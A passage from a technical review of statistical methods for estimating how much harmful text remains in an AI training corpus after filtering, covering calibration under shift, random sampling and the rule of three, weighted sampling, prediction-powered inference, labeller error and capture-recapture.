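E[(Y − s(X)) h(X) | s(X)] = 0

where E is an average over the labelled population. Among papers scored 0.8, for example, 80% must be harmful, and the same must hold among forum posts scored 0.8.

In the example, 32.1% of flagged papers and 9.1% of flagged forum posts are harmful. Among unflagged documents, 0.58% of papers and 0.10% of forum posts are harmful. Scoring each document with the share for its group gives the correct prevalence in the corpus, 0.68%, and would also give the correct prevalence if the ratio of papers to forum posts were different.

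The general argument uses a weight w(x), which is how common a text is in the corpus divided by how common it is in the labelled population. In the example, w is 0.2 for papers (10% divided by 50%) and 1.8 for forum posts. The error of the average score in the corpus is then

p − average score = E[w(X) (Y − s(X))]

The equation holds only under covariate shift, because it uses labels from one collection in place of labels from the other. If w depends only on which groups a text belongs to, and the scores have no average error in any combination of those groups, the right-hand side is zero. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general result by Kim and colleagues, which allows groups with graded membership. If w is one of these groups, scores that are multicalibrated on the labelled population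 stay calibrated on the target. When the definition of harm changes too, groups based on the text alone are not enough.

A developer could instead estimate the right-hand side for a particular corpus, by weighting the errors on labelled documents, and add it to the average score. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses an estimator of this type. In the example, this correction would lower the estimate from 1.04% to 0.68%. But w is hard to estimate for real text, and a few labelled documents with very large weights can dominate the result. Multicalibration doesn't require the developer to know w, only to choose groups that capture it. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), earlier studies found that multicalibration performed as well as standard reweighting and often better.

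Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, apply this theory to prevalence. They prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate under covariate shift, and that ordinary calibration and the standard quantification methods don't guarantee one. In their simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. They also estimated employment rates across US states from census survey data and classified political texts from four countries with a language model. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both cases but was not guaranteed to remove it. They warn that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ.

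That warning is harder to follow for web text than for a survey, which has a fixed list of recorded features. Detommaso and colleagues offer two ways to group texts. One clusters them by their embeddings, which are numerical representations computed by a model. The other asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each text. A developer could ask, for example, whether a page is a news report or contains laboratory instructions. Their definition gives smaller groups weaker guarantees. The permitted squared error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the labelled population, so a group that makes up 1% of it may have ten times the typical error allowed for the whole. If forum posts were that rare among the labelled documents but made up most of the corpus, the estimate would depend mainly on the scores with the weakest guarantees.

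Computation is less of an obstacle than labels. *MCGrad* (Tax, Perini et al., 2025) presents a multicalibration algorithm that is designed for web-scale data and that Meta already uses in production.

### Whether the text determines the label

Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, argue that the right estimator depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label, a distinction Wu and Resnick later used. The adjusted count suits intrinsic labels, such as the author's identity, which precede the text, while averaging calibrated probabilities suits extrinsic labels, which are readers' judgements of a finished text. Card and Smith treat honest disagreement between annotators as part of the probability to be estimated, not as error.

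They tested this by training classifiers on documents from one period and estimating label shares in a later one. For extrinsic labels, they used the framing of news articles and whether shoppers found Amazon reviews helpful. Averaging the scores of a classifier tuned for calibration gave the lowest average error on both datasets, and the adjusted count did worse than the raw count. For intrinsic labels, they used the city that a Yelp review came from and the sentiment of tweets, taken from emoticons that had been in the text. No method was clearly best on these two datasets. On all four datasets, assuming no change since the training period gave a smaller average error than the raw count.

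The adjusted count clearly did best only when Card and Smith deleted tweets to create a large change in prevalence. They question whether such artificial tests resemble real data, since the natural changes they observed were small. But the change is large for a web filter, where prevalence may be 30% or more in the benchmark set and 0.1% in the corpus. Their results over time are therefore weak evidence that a developer can skip the correction.

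Wu and Resnick build the choice of assumption into a procedure that they call Calibrate-Extrapolate:

1. Score every item in a base collection and label a sample of them, with extra items from the rarer score ranges.
2. Fit a calibration curve, which gives the harmful share at each score.
3. Combine the curve with the scores of the whole base collection. This gives the base prevalence and the distribution of scores within each class.
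4. Score the target collection and carry over one property from the base, either the calibration curve or the two class distributions.

A developer who carries over the curve estimates prevalence by averaging the calibrated scores, while one who carries over the class distributions estimates it by matching score distributions. The class distributions must come from step 3 and not directly from the labelled sample, where the extra items distort them.

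Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of label with a strong and a weak classifier. Prevalence in the base collections was between 20% and 31%.

| Labels | Classifier | True prevalence in target | Estimate from fixed curve | Estimate from fixed class distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Intrinsic | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Extrinsic | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
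| Extrinsic | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Assuming a fixed curve understates changes in prevalence. In the second row, prevalence tripled from 20% to 60%, but the estimate rose to only 24%. Assuming fixed class distributions exaggerates changes. In the last row, prevalence rose by two points, but the estimate was 98%. With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused errors of only three to seven points. But a classifier that is strong at these prevalences may be weak for rare content, as the two-score classifier was.

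### Toxic text and dangerous knowledge

Wu and Resnick treat toxicity as a case of covariate shift, and their estimates for comments on news stories give this some support. After the Perspective API changed in May 2022, the estimates that assumed fixed class distributions dropped sharply, while those that assumed a fixed calibration curve barely moved. However, part of this stability may only reflect the fixed curve's tendency to understate every change.

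A single calibration curve would still be wrong for a varied corpus. In the same study, a YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with that score. Web pages vary far more than comments on three platforms, so a developer would need to calibrate scores separately for different groups of pages, including a group for pages that quote abuse to report or criticise it.

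Labels for dangerous knowledge also depend mainly on a text's content rather than its author's intent. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist implies a negative prevalence. This is direct evidence against fixed class distributions, because the negative value arose from harmless test documents very unlike those on the web.

Covariate shift is therefore the better starting point for dangerous knowledge too, but it is harder to use. Averaging probabilities is reliable only if every kind of text in the corpus also appears among the labelled examples. González and colleagues take this condition from Tasche's work and describe it as hard or impossible to verify. If the labelled examples are nearly all papers, they contain no information about how often a forum post with a given score is harmful, and choosing different groups cannot supply it.

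Labelling forum posts would fill this gap, but a few would not be enough. In the invented example, the classifier misses half of the harmful forum posts, and only about one in a thousand unflagged posts is harmful. A developer would have to label several thousand unflagged posts to estimate that rate even roughly.

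## Sampling the corpus and labelling the sample

A developer who has to label documents from the corpus anyway can pick them at random and count the harmful ones. If every document is equally likely to be selected and k of the n sampled documents are harmful, k/n is an unbiased estimate of prevalence. This requires no assumption about shift, because the labels come from the corpus itself rather than a benchmark set. A random sample of the kept documents gives an estimate of residual prevalence in the same way, and the developer doesn't need to know the filter's sensitivity.

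The chances of selection can also differ between documents, as long as the developer knows them and none is zero. Statisticians call a sample drawn this way a probability sample. The web documents that O'Brien and colleagues labelled are not a probability sample, because the blocklist had flagged all of them.

The drawback is the number of labels required. The estimate's relative standard error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful documents in the sample. Estimating prevalence to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 harmful documents. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that means labelling about 96,000 documents. In the running example's filtered corpus, where about 5 documents per 100,000 are harmful, it means labelling about 1.9 million. The size of the corpus hardly matters, since 60,000 labels are about as informative for 400 million documents as for 4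 million.

### The rule of three

Showing that a corpus contains very little harmful text takes fewer labels than measuring the exact amount. Suppose a developer labels n random documents and finds none harmful. If the true share is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

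p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written mainly for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has seen no complications in 30 operations can only conclude that the risk is probably below 10%.

To show that fewer than 5 documents per 100,000 are harmful, a developer needs 60,000 clean labels (3/0.00005). The last column of the table gives the chance that the filtered corpus in the running example would produce a clean sample of each size.

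| Clean labels | Upper bound per 100,000 | Harmful documents that could remain among 395.6 million | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 396,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 39,600 | 22% |
| 60,000 | 5 | 19,800 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 1 | 4,000 | almost none |

A filter that leaves about 5 harmful documents per 100,000 will therefore nearly always fail a test for fewer than 5 per 100,000. The true rate would have to be below 0.4 per 100,000, about a thirteenth of the bound, for a sample of 60,000 to have an 80% chance of containing no harmful documents. In the running example, the most likely result is two or three harmful documents. If there are three, the 95% interval is 1 to 15 per 100,000, or about 4,000 to 58,000 harmful documents in the whole filtered corpus.

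An upper bound is also a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a developer labels 3,000 documents from each of a corpus's 20 equal-sized sources and finds nothing harmful. The upper bound for each source is 0.1%, so the average is also 0.1%, but pooling all 60,000 labels gives a bound of 0.005% for the corpus.

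Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with a prior distribution describing what was known beforehand. They point out that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers. After 60,000 clean labels, for instance, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 5 per 100,000, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 3.2. They therefore recommend a prior based on real information. This advice suits surgery, but most of what a developer knows beforehand about a filter is its benchmark performance, which the sample is supposed to check.

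### How lawyers test the discarded pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must find the relevant documents in a collection too large to read. Software ranks the documents, and people review only the highest-ranked ones. In an elusion test, the lawyers draw a random sample of the unreviewed documents and check it for relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population, which is the same quantity as residual prevalence.

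The same paper describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the size needed for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that people who quote this margin just mean a random sample of about 2,400. The margin assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, and is no use when relevant documents are rare. If a sample of 2,399 contains no harmful documents, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.125%. In the running example, that is higher than the prevalence before filtering, so the test could not show that the filter had removed anything.

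*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) identifies another mistake, which is repeating a test until it passes. Some review teams stop when a sample contains no relevant documents, a rule called "accept on zero". If the sample does contain some, they add it to the training data, retrain the software and test again. This makes the result too optimistic, because the process tends to stop on a sample that has no relevant documents by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing and the retraining achieves nothing, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is 40%. A developer who keeps lowering a filter's threshold until a sample contains no harmful documents has the same problem. The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample after the last change to the filter and report whatever it contains.

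### Drawing risky documents more often

Most labels in a plain random sample go to documents that nobody would suspect of being harmful. A developer can find more harmful documents by sampling high-scoring ones more often, and then correct the estimate by weighting each sampled document in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of the kept documents in the running example contains 16,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents that the filter missed. The developer splits 60,000 labels evenly between this group and the rest.

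| Group | Documents | Harmful | Labels | Harmful documents found, on average | Documents that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by score | 3,956,240 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 121 | 132 |
| Other 99% | 391,667,760 | 4,000 | 30,000 | 0.3 | 13,056 |

Multiplying each group's count by its weight and adding the results gives 20,000 on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The sample contains about 40 times as many harmful documents as a plain one would, but the standard error falls only from about 11,500 documents to 7,400, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Moving labels back to that group, with 10,000 for the top 1% and 50,000 for the rest, lowers the standard error to about 6,100.

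Weighting cannot correct the estimate when the sample misses the harmful documents with very low scores. In the even split, the sample from the other 99% contains no harmful documents about three times in four. The estimate is then about 16,000, and the usual formula treats the low-scoring group as certain to contain none. A typical 95% interval would run from 13,200 to 18,800 and exclude the true figure. The rule of three allows for this uncertainty and shows that the low-scoring group could contain up to 39,000 harmful documents. A forum post that explains a dangerous technique in plain words may well be in this group, and the only way to find out how many such posts there are is to label low-scoring documents.

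*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine predictions to get more precise estimates from a limited number of labels. It reports severe undercoverage on a rare-event dataset, meaning that its intervals missed the true value far too often. This too may be because the samples contained too few rare events.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Each item j with C_j views and a risk score s_j gets the weight

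w_j = C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε)

and its chance of selection on each draw, p_j, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponent ν controls how strongly views affect selection, and γ does the same for the risk score. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

Let Y be 1 for an item that breaks the rules and 0 for any other. The estimated share of views that went to such items is

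Σ(C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ(C_i / p_i)

where both sums run over the sampled items. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which builds on work from 1943. To apply it to a training corpus, a developer could replace views with the number of tokens in a document or the number of times the model will read it, or set C to 1 to count documents.

Dobi and colleagues keep Pinterest's actual prevalence confidential, but they report that using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. They also simulated a population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. At γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower than at γ = 1. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring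 items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

To detect this problem, Pinterest tracks the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative:

(Σa_i)² / Σa_i², where a_i = C_i / p_i

In the simulation, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample size at γ = 4. A low value is a warning sign, but it does not measure precision, because the formula does not account for which items are violating. In the two-group example above, 60,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 30,600, even though the weighted sample is more precise than a plain one. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violating items.

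They also tested the method with worse risk scores. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. This is reassuring about gradual decline, but the test doesn't cover a kind of harmful content that the scores miss completely, which is the case that matters most for a filtered corpus. The published settings imply that only about three in a million violating items would score below 0.1 before the deterioration, and about 1.5% after severe deterioration.

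Pinterest uses a language model, with a prompt reviewed by policy experts, to label between 10,000 and 100,000 sampled items per policy each day. Risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models affect only which items enter the sample, so the measurement does not rely on those models to identify the content they missed. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with a majority vote of three human reviewers and with labels from policy experts. Afterwards, people re-label a random part of the daily sample. Because these items come from the same sampling design, they show the language model's error rates on the content being measured. A separately assembled test set could give the wrong rates if, for instance, popular content is harder to judge.

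### Combining machine labels with trusted ones

Once a developer has trusted labels for a random part of the corpus, they can use them to correct a machine's count of the whole. Prediction-powered inference takes the share of the corpus that the machine flags and subtracts the machine's average error on the trusted sample:

estimate = q − average of (machine label − trusted label)

The machine's bias appears in both terms and cancels. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that this method is a special case of an estimator that statisticians developed in the 1990s for missing data. The method is unbiased for any fixed machine predictor, however bad, and the predictor's quality affects only the precision. This guarantee requires the trusted labels to be a random sample of the same corpus.

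The loss of precision can be severe for rare content. In the running example, the trusted sample contains only about 60 harmful documents, but the filter also wrongly flags about 600 harmless ones. Correcting for these false positives adds more noise than the filter's count of the full corpus removes. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) describes the variance of this correction as the main bottleneck when trusted labels are scarce.

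PPI++, a tuned version, multiplies the machine labels by a factor λ that minimises the variance. Setting λ = 0 removes the machine labels, leaving only a count of the harmful documents in the trusted sample. In the running example the best λ is about 0.087, almost exactly the filter's precision, so each flagged document in effect counts as 8.7% of a harmful one.

The table compares the methods' standard errors, in percentage points, for a true prevalence of 0.1% and 60,000 trusted labels from the unfiltered corpus. The machine's sensitivity is 95% throughout.

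| Machine's false positive rate | Trusted sample alone | Adjusted count | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, using the filter's output on 400 million documents improves the estimate no more than having 9% more trusted labels would. At a rate of 0.01%, it improves the estimate as much as having seven times as many trusted labels would. The filter's flags are all zero on the kept documents, so they don't improve an estimate for those documents alone. For that, a developer would need another model's labels, or at least the filter's scores.

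Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the adjusted count in large samples, unless the machine makes no errors. The tuned version has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. Language models judged the answers, and the methods used human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the plain one, and 76 to 96 with the adjusted count.

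The proof also holds for rare content, but the gains may differ in size there, since the prevalences in their simulations ranged from 10% to 90%. Chen, Lu and colleagues also assume that the trusted labels are a random sample and leave distribution shift to future work. Lee and colleagues found that when the labelled set differs from the target data only in prevalence, prediction-powered inference is biased but the adjusted count is not.

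### When the labeller's mistakes outnumber the harmful documents

All of these methods assume that the trusted labels are correct, but when harmful text is this rare, even a very good labeller is not accurate enough. A sample of 60,000 kept documents from the running example contains about three harmful ones. A labeller that catches all three but has a false positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 60 harmless documents. The resulting estimate is about 105 harmful documents per 100,000, which is about 21 times the true figure and slightly higher than the prevalence before filtering.

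Labelling more documents would not reduce the bias, because the number of false positives would grow in proportion to the sample. The adjusted count could remove the bias, but measuring the labeller's false positive rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000 would take about ten million harmless documents with trusted labels.

Having experts review only the documents that the first labeller flags, about 63 here, takes much less work. The experts must still be very accurate, because these documents are the hardest to judge. If they wrongly uphold one false positive in 20, they add about three documents to the count of harmful documents, which doubles it.

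Re-reviewing flagged documents cannot find the harmful ones that the first labeller missed. At a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate would be 10% too low, which is small compared with the sampling error. But if a language model misses some kind of harm entirely, the experts never see it. They could check a random sample of the unflagged documents, but those contain so few harmful ones that the rule of three applies again.

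Experts have trouble with flagged documents partly because the definition of harm is uncertain. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are rarely innocuous, and that experts usually judge them borderline under the policy. A slightly broader definition could turn many of these false positives into true positives. In HateDay, the three annotators disagreed about 6.6% of the tweets, while only 0.7% were hateful. Many of the disagreements may have been about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, but even a small share of them could considerably change the estimated prevalence of hate.

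*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares labellers with experts on a set of adult content balanced between violating and acceptable items. A majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 2.8 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.8%. The language model GPT-5 had a rate 0.5 points below the single reviewer's with one prompt and 16.5 points above it with another, though the second prompt also found more of the violating items. The wording of a prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of labeller. These rates would probably be much lower on random documents, because Pinterest includes difficult cases in its expert-labelled sets, but they show why a developer should measure a labeller on the sample itself.

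Tian and colleagues measure agreement between labellers separately from correctness, since labellers who misread the policy in the same way can still agree. When the policy changes, experts relabel the same items under the new version, which shows how many labels change. A developer who stores the sampled documents could do the same after revising a definition of harm, without drawing a new sample.

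### How rarity changes human judgement

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that there was none, although their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The effect was larger when people were told after each answer whether it was right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were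 rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Most of the studies used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, far higher than in a filtered corpus.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether proposed scientific studies were ethical enough to go ahead. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a similar task with coloured dots, people began to call purple dots blue when blue ones became rare, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent.

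Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and perhaps slightly reversed. Labellers who judge web pages against a written definition, and never learn whether they were right, are in much the same position as the people who judged the research proposals, so they may count too many borderline pages as harmful. If a developer compares the corpus before and after filtering, labellers could apply a broader definition to the filtered version and make the filter look less effective than it is. The developer can prevent this by mixing documents from both versions and not telling the labellers which is which.

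Adding more labellers does not always help, because rarity can bias them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students received no feedback during the main task, but they knew how common the cancerous cells were. At a prevalence of 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about an item, adding people makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

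Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the images without known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. In another approach, the researchers kept the share at 20% but asked people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the feedback images to recalibrate both the individual answers and the group averages. Groups of nine then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes, and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

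At that rate, a sample of 60,000 documents would produce 1,800 false alarms, so this method would suit a filtered corpus only as a first stage before expert review. A developer could also mix known harmful documents into the sample to keep labellers alert and to measure how many they miss. Those documents would have to come from an existing collection, so the measured sensitivity would apply only to the kinds of harm in that collection.

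## Estimating what the filter missed

A random sample of the kept documents gives an unbiased estimate of residual prevalence, but it requires so many labels that developers and auditors often use indirect methods instead. They run a second classifier over the kept documents, compare what two filters found, or plant known harmful documents and count how many the filter catches. All three methods depend on assumptions about the harmful documents the filter missed, which are unusual because they got past it.

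### Why the remaining documents are harder to detect

A filter removes the harmful documents that are easy to detect, so those that remain don't resemble the ones used to measure the classifier's sensitivity. This violates the adjusted count's assumption that the two groups are similar, even if the original corpus differed from the benchmark set only in prevalence.

In the running example, the filter caught 380,000 of 400,000 harmful documents. Suppose the developer now runs a second classifier with a published sensitivity of 90%, and that this figure is correct for the unfiltered corpus. The second classifier could still do much better on the documents that the filter removed than on those it missed (invented figures):

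| Harmful documents | Number | Flagged by the second classifier | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 380,000 | 350,000 | 92% |
| Missed by the filter | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| All | 400,000 | 360,000 | 90% |

Harmful text with plain wording or an unusual format can get past both classifiers, and text written to evade filters is likely to do so. If the developer applies the adjusted count to the kept documents, using a sensitivity of 90% and the correct false positive rate, the estimate is about 11,000 harmful documents, but 20,000 actually remain.

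Let r₁ be the filter's sensitivity, r₂ the second classifier's overall sensitivity, and c the second classifier's sensitivity on the harmful documents that the filter removed. Then

sensitivity on the missed documents = (r₂ − r₁c)/(1 − r₁)

When r₁ is 95%, each percentage point by which c exceeds r₂ lowers the sensitivity on the missed documents by 19 points, so a gap of about two points lowers it from 90% to 50%. This multiplier grows as the filter improves.

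The false positive rate also changes, which can cause a larger error when the content is rare. Suppose the second classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents in the unfiltered corpus, and the filter removed half of those flagged documents. The second classifier's false positive rate on the kept documents is then about 0.5%. Using 1% in the adjusted count gives an estimated residual prevalence of −0.55%, or about minus 2.2 million documents.

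A developer can partly correct for the selection effect by running both classifiers on labelled harmful documents and measuring the second one's sensitivity only on those the filter missed. But a filter with 95% sensitivity misses only about 50 of every 1,000 labelled harmful documents, so with a set of that size the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It would also apply only to the kinds of harmful text in the labelled set.

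### Checking one filter with others

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on text that mentioned named people, drawn from five Common Crawl samples of about 103,000 English pages each. Two filters were lists of offensive words, three were toxicity classifiers, and two were quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source. One quality filter used Wikipedia as that source, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

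Quality filters don't target harm directly, but they might still remove some toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this by counting how many of the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers remained after filtering. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model for the quality filter | Sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | Relative change in the flagged share |
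|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 93.5% | +10% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | +26% |

Removing 15% of the sentences at random would have kept 85% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia filter kept 93.5%, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before. (A table in the paper gives 90.5% instead of 93.5%, which would still mean an increase of about 6%.)

These figures can't be converted into an amount of harmful text, because nobody checked the flagged sentences by hand. The most frequent matches on the word lists included "sex", "slave" and "married to", which also occur in plenty of harmless sentences. The comparison is still good evidence that the quality filters did not work as safety filters. If few flagged sentences had survived, that would have been much weaker evidence that the filters did work, since a filter and the tools used to check it can miss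 the same things.

### Estimating the total from the overlap of two filters

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used it to estimate remaining defects since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's finds as one catch. Eick's team tried it on 13 review sessions but did not know the true number of defects in any of them. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two people looking for papers for a literature survey.

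Let H be the unknown number of harmful documents. One filter finds n₁ of them, the other finds n₂, and both find m. If the filters' finds are independent, the first filter catches the same share of the second filter's finds as of all harmful documents:

m/n₂ = n₁/H, so H = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two filters together find n₁ + n₂ − m different documents. Subtracting this from H gives the number that both missed:

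missed by both = (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m

The two classifiers in the table above found 380,000 and 360,000 harmful documents, with 350,000 in common, so together they found 390,000. The formula gives a total of about 390,860, which leaves about 860 that both missed. The true number missed by both is 10,000. The estimated total is only 2% too low, but the estimate of what remains is too low by a factor of almost 12.

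This estimate is wrong, but it looks precise because the corpus is large. The usual variance formula gives a standard error of about 31 documents, so the 95% interval for the number of documents missed by both is roughly 800 to 920.

The overlap would be almost the same if 10,000 harmful documents were invisible to both filters and the filters detected the other 390,000 independently. The formula would then correctly estimate the number of documents the filters can detect, but the estimate would exclude the 10,000 they can't.

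*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the standard assumptions of capture-recapture: the population stays the same between searches, every item is equally likely to be captured, the searches are independent, and nobody misidentifies an item. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) weakens the second assumption, requiring only one of the two searches to be equally likely to find each item. A random sample of the corpus with accurate labels would meet this condition, but the developer would then be sampling directly, so capture-recapture would not reduce the number of labels needed.

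With a third filter, the developer can allow for some dependence between pairs of filters, but must still assume that there is no interaction among all three. Testing this assumption would require the documents that every filter missed.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports two searches of a sample of 2,000 markets. A keyword search flagged 49, a search by meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30. The small-sample version of the formula gives an estimated total of 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. Searches that tend to find the same items make this estimate too low, so the paper uses it to diagnose how the searches fail rather than as a total.

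Stranisci and Hardmeier's classifiers show how badly the assumptions can fail on web text. The Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check 2,155 and a FastText classifier 2,649. The published overlaps give three different estimates for the same text:

| Pair of classifiers | Flagged by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API and Profanity Check | 413 | 2,400 |
| Perspective API and FastText | 353 | 3,400 |
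| Profanity Check and FastText | 948 | 6,000 |

Profanity Check and FastText together flagged about 3,860 different sentences, so the first two estimates are lower than the number already flagged. The Perspective API flagged few sentences, and the other classifiers flagged most of those too, probably because they were the most obvious cases. The highest estimate isn't necessarily the best one, because unchecked flags include false positives, which raise the estimate.

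*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct and the other contains some false items, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the second list's precision. The error can be larger when both filters are imperfect. Suppose both classifiers in the running example wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents, independently of each other. Using their raw flags in the formula gives about 49 million harmful documents instead of 400,000. The developer therefore has to check samples of the flagged documents first and use only those confirmed as harmful.

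### Planting known documents

A developer can also mix known harmful documents into the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter removes. This measures sensitivity directly. If the filter catches a share r of the planted documents and C real ones, the estimated number of real documents that it missed is

C(1 − r)/r

The weak point of this method is the choice of documents to plant. If the developer in the running example plants 1,000 scientific papers and the filter catches 980, then with C at 380,000 the estimate is about 7,800 missed documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 5,000 to 12,000. The true figure is 20,000. The estimate is too low because the corpus also contains forum posts and transcripts, which the filter catches less often. Planting 100,000 papers would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

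O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist test had the same limit, because its target documents were mostly papers and rewritten papers. A developer could also plant forum posts, but someone would first have to find or write them. Posts found by a classifier are ones a classifier can detect, and posts written by a language model may be more explicit or more uniform than real ones.

Planted documents are more useful for finding a filter's weaknesses than for estimating how much harmful content it missed. If the filter misses half of the planted forum posts, the developer has found a weakness, even without knowing how many harmful forum posts the corpus contains.

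### Missed faces in CommonPool

An audit of DataComp CommonPool shows what a second detector can achieve when people check its finds. CommonPool consists of 12.8 billion links to captioned web images for training image models. To protect people's privacy, its curators ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images, and the standard download script blurs every face SCRFD found. In the curators' own comparison, SCRFD had 90.5% sensitivity and 75.9% precision, while Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, had 93.8% sensitivity and 86.1% precision.

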